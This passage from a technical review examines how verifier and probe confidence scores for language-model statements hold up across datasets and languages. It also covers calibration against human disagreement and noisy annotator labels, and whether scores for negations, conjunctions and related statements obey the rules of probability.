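To find out what had gone wrong, Stacey and colleagues trained and tested a separate linear probe on each dataset. These probes still performed well, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but a direction that separated good answers from bad ones in one dataset did not do so in another.

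*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same pattern. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets reached 0.61 to 0.96. Rescaling the old score cannot recover that difference. The user needs to train a new probe, which takes many more labels than Platt scaling.

Both studies measure only ranking, so they don't show whether the probes that transferred were calibrated. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) measured calibration for a probe that predicts whether a video model has enough evidence to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark was 14 per cent at the old threshold and 87 per cent at a threshold chosen on the new data. These figures add up to about 100, which suggests that the probe had given nearly every case the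 same wrong verdict and that the new threshold mostly reversed it.

### Recalibration across languages and subjects

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether a correction still works when the language or subject changes. Instead of correctness labels, their method uses agreement between a model's two answers to the same question. One version fits isotonic regression to the average token probability of an answer. Another learns a new score from the model's activations, then recalibrates it. The table shows the ECE against actual correctness when the calibration and test data differed.

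| Change | Raw token probability | Recalibrated token probability | Recalibrated learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of mathematics problems | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Recalibrating token probabilities cut their average ECE from 0.102 to 0.045 when the calibration and test questions came from the same mathematics dataset. When the questions came from different mathematics datasets, the same kind of correction gave a higher ECE than no correction and raised the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.153. Zollo and colleagues infer that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. If the model's accuracy also differs, a base-rate correction might recover some of the lost calibration. The learned score transferred better, but its advantage over raw token probabilities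 on the mathematics datasets was tiny.

For computer programs, the evidence again concerns only ranking. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had language models write programs and then judge them. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe that predicted whether the model's verdict was right had an AUROC of 0.761 within one programming language and 0.668 when transferred to another. When the probe was transferred between two benchmarks, its AUROC was close to chance in both directions.

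Probes for whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but largely because they recognised problems that the model tends to get wrong. After a change of programming language, no method's AUROC was above 0.64 among programs written for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, 55 per cent of programs were correct on one benchmark and 40 per cent on the other. A calibrated score would have had to adjust for this difference, but AUROC doesn't show whether any method's scores did.

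### Is there a stable truth direction?

A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the model's activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that language models represent truth along such a direction, and that this direction carries over between datasets. Critics reply that a probe learns whatever separates true from false in its training data, including features unrelated to truth.

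*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks the critics' explanation by training classifiers on wording alone, without any language model. These classifiers were close to chance on most of the truth datasets, so simple word patterns can't explain the probes' success there. The results for transfer between datasets are less reassuring. A wording classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another had an accuracy of 0.00 on statements that one number is smaller than another. The published probe for Llama-2-13B also got nearly every label backwards, with an accuracy of 0.07. The probe for the larger Llama-2-70B reached 0.55, barely better than guessing.

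The answer can also depend on which layer researchers probe, so two groups studying the same model could reach opposite conclusions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about which country a city is in. The probes were nearly perfect on these statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and they transferred less well to tasks that took more steps.

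Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think both sides are partly right, because general and specific truth directions can exist in the same model. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all these kinds of data together worked well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that a failed transfer may mean only that the training data were too narrow to find the general direction.

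That conclusion is sound, but the joint probe doesn't prove that a general direction would work on new kinds of statement. In a space with thousands of dimensions, one direction can combine a separate cue for each kind, and the joint probe had trained on every kind it was tested on. *The Confidence Manifold* includes a harder test, which trained probes on three datasets and tested them on another. Training on three datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone raised AUROC by 0.23 to 0.42 for Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3B on two question-answering datasets. The gain is hard to explain if each dataset has its own unrelated signal.

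Experiments that change one factor at a time can show which changes make a given probe fail. Such a failure doesn't rule out a stable direction, since broader training might find one. A successful transfer is good evidence for such a direction only if the old and new data share no simpler cue, such as answer length.

Even a perfectly stable direction would determine only the order of the scores. The probability that corresponds to a given value of w·h + b also depends on where true and false statements fall along the direction, and the shifting cut-offs in the medical study suggest that this varies with writing style. Each new kind of statement would still require new labels, but a stable direction would reduce the number needed, because a correction with one or two parameters might be enough.

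## Studies of human judgement: statements on which people disagree

The tests so far compared scores with labels of 0 or 1, and many of those labels came from people, who don't always agree. Suppose 70 out of 100 people call a statement plausible and 30 call it implausible. Most datasets keep only the majority label, which here is 1. A verifier that matches majority labels should score this statement close to 1, while one that matches the share of people who call it plausible should score it 0.7.

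The majority label also depends on how many people vote. If 70 per cent of a population would call a statement plausible, the majority label from randomly chosen voters will be "plausible" with probability 0.70 for one voter, 0.78 for three, 0.84 for five, and nearly 1 for 100. A score calibrated to majority labels from five voters would therefore be underconfident about majority labels from 100.

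### The ChaosNLI test

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that a predictor should count as perfectly calibrated if its scores exactly match the share of people who choose each label, but it doesn't when calibration is measured against majority labels. For statements that 70% of people judge true, the predictor's score is 0.7 but the majority label is always 1, a gap of 0.3. For statements that 20% judge true, the label is always 0 and the gap is 0.2. With two labels, the gap equals the minority's share, so this ideal predictor looks worse the more people disagree.

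To test the argument, Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Annotators decided whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The dataset's creators picked pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new votes on each. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the second describes her as sewing. Of 100 people, 35 chose "correct", 34 "incorrect" and 31 "neither".

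Baan and colleagues compared the human shares for about 1,500 of these pairs with the output of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the human shares. With two labels, this is the absolute difference between the score and the share.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE against majority labels | Average distance from human shares |
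|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| The human shares themselves | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The human shares have the worst ECE in the table. The label with the largest share is always the majority label, so their accuracy is 1, but that share averages only 0.75. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's ECE but barely brought its probabilities closer to the human shares, even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test pairs to favour the method. After scaling, there were fewer very large mismatches but also fewer near-perfect matches. On average, RoBERTa was more certain than people before scaling and less certain afterwards.

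To set a realistic target, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and used the vote shares among those 20 as predictions. These predictions differed slightly from the shares among all 100 votes, but RoBERTa's errors were far larger, with or without scaling.

An ECE of 0.25 is higher than one would expect on ordinary data, because the pairs were already borderline. The error comes from collapsing the votes into a majority label. Someone who knows that 70 of 100 people chose a label should be certain, not 70 per cent confident, that it is the majority label. If each pair's label were instead the vote of one randomly chosen person, the human shares would have an ECE of zero apart from sampling noise. Calibration to the judgement of a random person is therefore still well defined.

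The share of people who accept a statement has one advantage over a true-or-false label, because with 100 votes we can estimate that share for a single statement and compare the verifier's score with it directly. In the earlier example, a verifier gave 0.7 to both physical statements with a rate of 0.9 and social statements with a rate of 0.5. If those rates were the share of people who accept each statement, the average distance between score and share would be 0.2, which would reveal the grouping loss that ordinary calibration misses.

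### Recalibrating to majority labels

Recalibrating a model on majority labels can make its confidence a worse match for individual annotators' labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated three clusters of cases. Annotators agreed completely on two clusters and split 70 to 30 between two labels on the middle one. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised the ECE against randomly drawn annotators' labels from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent.

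The majority label in the middle cluster is always the same, so raising the confidence there, up to 1, keeps lowering the log loss. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the scores more extreme. If the clusters are equally large, a confidence of 1 where 0.7 is right adds 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10 to the error, which is about all of the error Tao and colleagues measured. Platt scaling and binning had the same problem.

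Their remedy is to fit the correction to the annotators' shares instead. On four benchmarks, two of them with simulated annotators, the best version's ECE against annotators' labels was 55 to 87 per cent lower than that of ordinary temperature scaling. A temperature fitted to one randomly chosen vote per item did as well as one fitted to the full shares, since the randomness of single votes averages out over many items.

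*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people consider cyberbullying messages to be, found that majority labels did much less harm. It measured the distance between a model's output and the annotators' shares in three ways. Recalibrating on majority labels alone achieved 87 to 95 per cent of the improvement from recalibrating on the shares.

These results are compatible. A badly overconfident model needs softer scores under either target, so calibrating to majority labels moves them in the right direction. The model in the simulation was already underconfident about the majority label, so the correction moved its scores away from the vote shares. Individual votes should still be used when they are available, since this requires no further annotation. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends the same for training, because the full set of votes estimates the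 probability of a label far better than a single vote does.

### Labels that are themselves probabilities

A label can also arrive as a probability, such as an expert's stated confidence or the fraction of annotators who accept a statement. For this case, Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a small change to binned ECE. In place of the share of true statements in each bin b, it uses the average of the probability labels:

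SMECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in b − average label in b|

Here n_b is the number of statements in the bin and n is the total. If every label is 0 or 1, the measure is ordinary binned ECE. "Soft mean" refers to averaging the probability labels, and the measure is unrelated to smooth calibration error.

In Leznik's simulation, a model that output exactly the right probabilities had an SMECE of zero. Its ordinary ECE was about 0.115, whether there were 500 cases or 10,000. An overconfident model had an ECE of 0.039, so ECE wrongly ranked it as the better calibrated of the two.

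To compute ECE, Leznik turned every probability above one half into a label of 1 and every other probability into 0, which repeats the majority-vote problem. If the labels were drawn at random according to the probabilities, the ECE of the exact model would shrink towards zero as the sample grew, as Leznik acknowledges. The simulation is therefore a good argument against rounding probability labels, but not against ECE.

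SMECE also treats each label as the correct probability, so a model that copies an overconfident expert gets a perfect SMECE. Because SMECE averages within bins, it would also be zero for a verifier that scored every statement 0.7 if half the statements had shares of 0.9 and half had shares of 0.5.

### When disagreement is error

The case for matching scores to the share of people who accept a statement is much weaker when the statement is objectively true or false. If 70 of 100 people accept a false statement, 0.7 predicts the vote well but is a bad estimate of the chance that the statement is true. Hanada and Futami (2026) take this view in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, where they assume that each case has one true label that nobody observes and that annotators sometimes get it wrong.

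Suppose annotators accept 90 per cent of true statements and 20 per cent of false ones. Among statements that a calibrated verifier scores at 0.9, the fraction of "true" votes will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Among those it scores at 0.1, the fraction will be 0.27. The verifier will look overconfident at both ends when judged by the votes, but recalibrating it to match them would make its scores less accurate as probabilities of truth.

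More votes from similar annotators would leave the average at 0.83. A majority of three would bring it to 0.89 if their errors were independent, which is closer but still not 0.9. If we know the error rates, we can undo the distortion exactly:

rate of truth = (v − a) / (b − a)

where v is the fraction of "true" votes, a is the rate at which annotators accept false statements, and b is the rate at which they accept true ones. In the example, (0.83 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.9. Hanada and Futami apply this correction to each annotator's labels before calculating a binned ECE or fitting a recalibration map. When a and b are close together, the division also magnifies any sampling noise in v.

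The error rates are usually unknown, but the pattern of agreement between annotators can reveal them. Three or more informative annotators are enough. Two will do if the verifier's high-scoring and low-scoring statements differ in their rate of truth. Either way, the method depends on three assumptions:

- An annotator's error rate is the same for all true statements, and the same for all false ones, whatever the verifier's score. Borderline statements can't be harder for people.
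- Annotators make their errors independently, given the true label and the score.
- We know which way round the labels go, for example because one annotator accepts true statements more often than false ones. Without this, swapping "true" and "false" throughout would fit the votes equally well.

Common misconceptions would violate the independence assumption. If many people wrongly believe that bats are blind, they will make the same error on that statement, and the method could count their agreement as accuracy.

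Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four tabular datasets with simulated annotators. Platt scaling fitted to the averaged votes increased the ECE against the true labels on all four. On income data, the ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.123, while corrected Platt scaling lowered it to 0.024. The test favoured the correction because the simulated error rates depended only on the annotator and the true label.

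They also used photographs of animals and vehicles labelled by three real people, for which the assumptions may not hold. On these photographs, recalibration to the average vote cut the ECE against the votes from 0.028 to 0.005 but raised the ECE against the reference labels. The corrected method lowered the ECE against the reference labels but raised it against the votes.

### Which target suits which statement

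The choice depends on what the statement claims and on what the user wants to know.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the score should match |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A cube has six faces | Whether the statement is true |
| Factual, about opinion | Most people would agree that experience is imperative to run a country | Whether most of a named population would agree |
| Opinion or judgement of plausibility | Experience is imperative to run a country | The share of a named population that agrees |
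| Underspecified | A man swallowed a paintball | Nothing, until someone supplies the missing details |

Majority labels are the right target for the second row, whose claim is true or false once we name a population. Vera's binary labels belong to the first row.

It is harder to tell whether the disagreement on the ChaosNLI pairs reflects error. Baan and colleagues take it to be mostly real, and the annotators worked under strict guidelines, though one could say that working a loom is weaving, so the people who called it sewing were mistaken. A reasonable check is to clarify the wording and ask again. If people then converge, the earlier votes contained error or ambiguity, and truth is the better target. If informed people still split, there may be no settled label, and only the share of votes is left to estimate.

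### How much people disagree about plausibility

The ratings Palta and colleagues collected on commonsense questions show that people often disagree even on benchmarks with an answer key. They took 125 questions about social situations from Social IQa and 125 about general knowledge from CommonsenseQA. Five people rated each of the 1,000 answers, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the social questions and 0.64 for the general ones.

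Agreement was higher, at 0.66 and 0.71, when people saw all the answers together and picked the best. The tasks use different scales, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people find it easier to compare answers than to rate one on an absolute scale, as a verifier must.

The second-best answers had average ratings of 2.9 and 3.2 out of 5, close to the point labelled "plausible" on the scale. A verifier like Vera, trained on true-or-false labels made from an answer key, therefore learns to give low scores to many statements that people find plausible.

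Some of this disagreement comes from flawed questions rather than different views of the world. Palta and colleagues inspected the 56 questions where the top-rated answer differed from the answer key, and most were ambiguous or had answers that didn't fit the question. On those from Social IQa, GPT-4 matched the key 54 per cent of the time and people 71 per cent. On the other Social IQa questions, the figures were 90 and 94 per cent. Better wording would probably remove much of the disagreement on the flawed questions.

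Eichel and Schulte im Walde studied simpler material, 1,733 events consisting of a subject, a verb and an object. About half, such as a law prohibiting discrimination, came from Wikipedia. They made the others by replacing two of the three words at random, producing events such as rain breaking a belly. After quality checks they had 15,571 ratings, or about nine per event. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by overlap, averaged 0.64. The table gives the number of events on which at least 70 per cent of raters agreed.

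| Source of event | Mostly rated plausible | Mostly rated implausible | No 70% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 622 | 11 | 229 |
| Random replacement | 309 | 46 | 516 |

Forty-three per cent of the events had no such majority. Raters disagreed more about the altered events, and only 5 per cent of those had a clear majority for "implausible". Events with abstract words tended to seem more plausible, perhaps because people can nearly always imagine a sensible reading of them, whereas a concrete event such as rain breaking a belly clashes with a fixed picture of the world.

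As a quality check, Eichel and Schulte im Walde removed raters who rejected more than three quarters of the Wikipedia events they saw, which may have biased the ratings towards "plausible". Even so, the ratings show that random replacement is an unreliable way to produce statements that people reject. This is a concern for Vera's training data, because its developers also made false statements by random replacement, though they changed only the subject. The figures don't give the error rate of Vera's labels, since a plausible event isn't necessarily a true statement.

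### Do language models reproduce the shares?

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, compared 35 models with 2,046 people, nearly all from the United States. The 4,407 statements ranged from "a ball is round" to political claims and aphorisms. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people judged each statement. For models, Nguyen and colleagues treated the probability of "yes", or its frequency in repeated answers, as the share of a simulated population that would answer "yes".

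One study scored each statement for how far it counts as common sense. The score is the square root of consensus times awareness. Consensus is 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of people who agree with the statement, and awareness is the share who correctly predict the majority view. For the claim that experience is imperative to run a country, 86 per cent agreed and 95 per cent expected others to agree, so the score is √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83. Factual statements scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale, as one would expect if facts leave less room for disagreement.

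When Nguyen and colleagues split the people into random halves, the halves' scores had a correlation of 0.60. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with those of the full group, and GPT-4o's only 0.13. Each half had only 11 or 12 answers per statement, which lowers the correlation between halves, so the real gap between the best model and people is probably wider than the difference between 0.60 and 0.43. By the standard formula for reliability, a model whose scores matched the population's exactly could have a correlation of about 0.87 with the full group.

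Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where people disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and training on human preferences push models towards a single answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) likewise notes that developers optimise language models to predict majority labels. Most of the 35 models date from 2022 to 2024, and the newest is GPT-5, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about current models.

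*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* supports the suspicion about tuning. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models' uncertainty correlated weakly to moderately with how divided people were over the same questions. Instruction tuning weakened this correlation and worsened calibration against correct answers. Human uncertainty was easier to predict from the models' activations than from their output probabilities, so a probe might estimate the share of people who agree with a statement better than P(True) does. Correlations don't show whether scores equal those shares, though, and a probe would still need recalibration on actual votes.

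The main practical obstacle is collecting enough votes on each statement. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, note that most language datasets have only three to five annotations per item, too few for a model to learn the shares well. With five votes, a share near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for 100 votes. When Khurana and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier on vote shares instead of majority labels, its output moved slightly closer to the annotators' shares, but it was still often very confident about messages on which the annotators disagreed.

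The share of people who accept a statement also depends on who votes. If 95 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of an equally large second group accept it, the overall share is 70 per cent. A verifier calibrated to that share would give the correct probability that a random member of the combined population accepts the statement, but it would be off by 25 percentage points for a random member of either group.

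## Do scores for related statements fit together?

A user can check a verifier's scores against one another without collecting labels or votes from people, because the rules of probability restrict which scores related statements can have. If a verifier gives 0.8 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the scores can't both be correct probabilities, whichever statement is true.

### The rules

A set of scores is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Coherent scores obey these rules, among others:

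- A statement and its negation sum to 1.
- A conjunction is no more probable than either part, so s(A and B) is at most s(A) and at most s(B).
- If A implies B, then s(A) is at most s(B).
- If exactly one of several statements must be true, their scores sum to 1.
- Two wordings of the same claim have the same score.

Vera computes each score from one statement alone, so nothing in its design makes the scores for related statements fit together, and calibration doesn't ensure this either. Suppose a verifier scores ten true statements and their negations.

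| Claims | Score of true version | Score of false version | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose a verifier scores ten statements and their negations. Ten of the twenty score 0.7, and seven of those are true; the other ten score 0.3, and three of those are true. The verifier is perfectly calibrated on this set, but six of the ten pairs break the negation rule, which requires the scores of a statement and its negation to sum to 1.

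Calibration does rule out scores for a statement and its negation that sum to too much or too little on average. If a population contains every statement along with its negation, half the statements are true, so calibrated scores average 0.5 and the pairs sum to 1 on average. An average sum far from 1 therefore shows, without any labels, that the scores are miscalibrated on that population.

Coherent scores can also be badly calibrated. A verifier could give 1 to every statement that is true in one consistent fictional world and 0 to every other statement. Its scores would satisfy every rule on the list, even if that world were very different from ours.

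### Vera's paired statements

Liu and colleagues collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had reported online, and wrote a corrected version of each. They published Vera's scores for nine of the resulting pairs. In three pairs, one version negates the other, so the scores should sum to 1. In the other six, the versions can't both be true but could both be false, so the sum should be at most 1.

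| False version / true version | Score of false | Score of true | Sum | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lunar eclipse the day after a solar one is possible / impossible | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.34 | 1 |
| A diagonal line in a triangle is possible / impossible | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.08 | 1 |
| If A sits next to B and B next to C, A must / may not sit next to C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| A cube has eight / six faces | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1.16 | At most 1 |
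| A house weighs one pound, like a pound of feathers / weighs more | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.12 | At most 1 |
| 70 is smaller / larger than 58 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 | At most 1 |
| A marble sinks / floats in mercury | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | At most 1 |
| Travel time is proportional to / independent of the number of cars | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.78 | At most 1 |
| Eating three cans in a minute takes six / three cats | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.72 | At most 1 |

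The eclipse scores are incoherent, and the false statement scores higher than the true one. The triangle scores have the same ranking error but are nearly coherent, and the scores for 70 and 58 are coherent and correct. Five of the nine pairs break a rule, which fits the weakness on paraphrases and negations that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. We can't tell from these pairs how often Vera breaks the rules in general, because Liu and colleagues picked them from claims that another model had got wrong.

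Recalibration wouldn't reliably help. A pair's scores sum to 1 exactly when their logits are z and −z. Temperature scaling preserves this because it divides both logits by the same number. A bias-only shift moves both logits in the same direction, so pairs that summed to 1 before the shift no longer do. The eclipse logits add up to 1.74 and the seating logits to −0.98, so no single shift could make both pairs sum to 1.

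The correction for a new base rate has the same side effect. In the earlier example, it lowered a score of 0.80 to 0.31 for a population where only a tenth of the statements are true. The same shift would lower the negation's score from 0.20 to 0.03, and the two scores would sum to 0.34. But nine tenths of the negations are true, so they need the opposite shift, which raises the negation's score to 0.69 and restores the sum to 1.

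### How often language models break the rules

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models' probability judgements were often incoherent and deviated systematically from the rules of probability, as people's judgements do. Later experiments measure the size of these deviations.

Li, He and Li (2026) tested the negation rule on 480 pairs of questions in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* They used 100 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels. For each label, they asked one question about whether it applied and another about whether it did not. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They scored Qwen both by the probability of "yes" as its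 first word and by the probability it stated.

| Score | Average distance of sum from 1 | Average sum | Same verdict on statement and negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |

Qwen's first-word scores rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, while its stated probabilities more often accepted both. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how one reads a score from the model. Jev's violations were larger where it was unsure. They averaged 0.142 for scores within 0.2 of the midpoint and 0.018 for scores at least 0.4 away.

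Jev's scores for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label applies, so calibrated scores would average 0.333 over the three, but Jev's averaged 0.380. A user can prove this kind of miscalibration without knowing which labels are correct. Li and colleagues also worded each negation as a choice between the other two labels ("either Y or Z" instead of "not X"). Jev's scores for the two wordings differed by 0.060, about as much as its negation error, so some of that error may be sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues add that a model could pass all their tests by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation. Those scores would be calibrated but would contain no information about the item.

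Extreme scores can also pass some tests merely because they are extreme. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used questions that take two steps to answer. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole should never be higher than confidence in the second step. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9 per cent of questions, mainly because nearly all of it was close to 1. But when the model gave several different answers to one question, its stated confidence in them added up to far more than 1.

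A score based on the share of agreeing answers among 16 samples used more of the scale and broke the two-step rule on 31 per cent of questions. It also changed by 0.163 on average when the question was paraphrased. Some of this is probably sampling noise, since two such shares that should both be 0.5 differ by about 0.14 on average. But Matta and colleagues report that using more samples increased their measure of sensitivity to wording.

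They also conclude that common ways of reducing calibration error leave these violations unchanged. But they found that asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22 per cent and its violations of the product rule for conjunctions by 41 per cent, though it barely affected sensitivity to paraphrase.

Recent frontier models do much better on simple rules. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them, and they nearly always passed basic checks such as the negation rule. The main test was of a harder rule, the law of total probability:

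P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability that a news source is careful. It also gives the source's report a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if the source is careless. The model should then give the report an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviated from this rule by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, deviated by 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near 0.5.

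Within every model, greater incoherence went with larger errors against the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because when two estimates of one quantity disagree, at least one must be wrong. Incoherence is still a useful warning sign when there are no labels. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. For GLM 5.3, most of the incoherence came from answers that varied with the wording, which averaging across wordings would reduce. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, much of it persisted in every wording.

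### Coherence of calibrated probes

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested calibrated probes instead of a model's answers. They used 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about which country a city is in, what a drug treats, and what a word means. About half the statements contained "not". Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and served as examples of neither true nor false. For each statement, the probe gives probabilities for true (T), false (F) and neither (N) that sum to 1.

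They wanted to measure how well a model's belief in a statement P holds up alongside other statements the model doesn't reject. They trained another probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P". Each sentence has the same label as P, unless x is false, in which case it is labeled "neither". The stability of P is the share of statements x for which T stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest T among the statements that the first probe classifies as true.

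This only makes sense if the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" fit together. Dies and colleagues prove that one distribution can produce all three sets exactly when

T(P given x) ≤ T(P)

F(P given x) ≤ F(P)

F(x) ≤ N(P given x) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

At most 0.21 per cent of pairs met these conditions for any model and domain. Because this test does not distinguish small violations from large ones, the study also measured the distance from coherence, which is the smallest root-mean-square change to the nine probabilities that would make them coherent.

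Suppose the probabilities of T, F and N are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for P, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for x, and 0.85, 0.06 and 0.09 for "Given x, P". For the conditional sentence, F is too high (0.06 against 0.03), and so is N (0.09 against a limit of 0.07). Both can be fixed without changing any probability by more than 0.02, and the distance is 0.013. The median distance was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words.

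Dies and colleagues call the probabilities approximately coherent, which seems fair for cities. The larger figures are harder to judge, because a change of 0.06 matters little to a probability of 0.9 but a lot to one of 0.02. The test checks only one pair at a time, so it can't show that all of a model's probabilities fit a single distribution, and it doesn't compare a statement with its negation. A second method, which probed sentences of the form "x and P", gave different estimates for "P and x", so it broke the rule about equivalent wordings.

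Average stability (the median across models) was 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. A statement's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. To test whether stability mattered beyond probability, Dies and colleagues paired statements with nearly equal probabilities but different stability, asked the models whether each was true, and then challenged the answer three times with prompts such as "Are you sure about that?". The models' support for the less stable statement changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11, so the effect is probably real but small.

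Calibration ties a probe's output to how often statements are true, false or neither. Different probes can meet that standard while disagreeing about a particular statement, so a calibrated output doesn't establish a unique credence, meaning the model's own degree of belief. Developers also don't train language models to maintain one coherent set of probabilities. The results depended on the method too, as a simpler probe produced larger departures from coherence, and the two ways of estimating conditional probability gave quite different levels of stability.

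Calibration is another reason to distinguish the probe's output from the model's confidence. Suppose a model is fully confident in 100 claims about drugs, and 30 of them are wrong. If the probe can't separate the wrong claims from the right ones, its calibrated output is 0.7 for each claim.

### Standards for attributing belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects the model should have learned about, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

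They give three reasons for requiring coherence. Standard theories of rational belief require it. A good measurement should give the same result for the same content, regardless of wording. And if a model strongly accepts "seven is larger than two" but not "two is smaller than seven", it is unclear what the model believes.

Their earlier work shows why accuracy is not enough. Their probes separated true from false statements with over 80 per cent accuracy on a dataset of common facts without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even for probes trained partly on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, since a probe's scores could be coherent while tracking what is true in some other possible world. A probing method that relied mainly on coherence was also fragile in their tests.

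*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a behaviourist approach. It infers a model's beliefs from its answers alone, then checks those beliefs for accuracy and logical coherence. This approach suits verifiers because most users see only the scores.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether coherence norms apply to language models. It argues that the models' training text is incoherent, and that their probabilities are not probabilities of propositions and don't measure strength of belief. This is a good objection to calling an incoherent model irrational, but a weaker one to testing a verifier for coherence, because anyone who reads a score of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance of truth is treating it as the probability of a proposition.

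### Is frequency enough?

A user who asks about every statement in one fixed form has a good case for ignoring coherence. If the verifier is calibrated on that population of statements, its scores give the right expected number of errors, and the scores of the negations are never used. The base-rate correction, for example, gives the right frequencies for the population it was meant for and breaks the negation rule only if someone also applies it to the negations.

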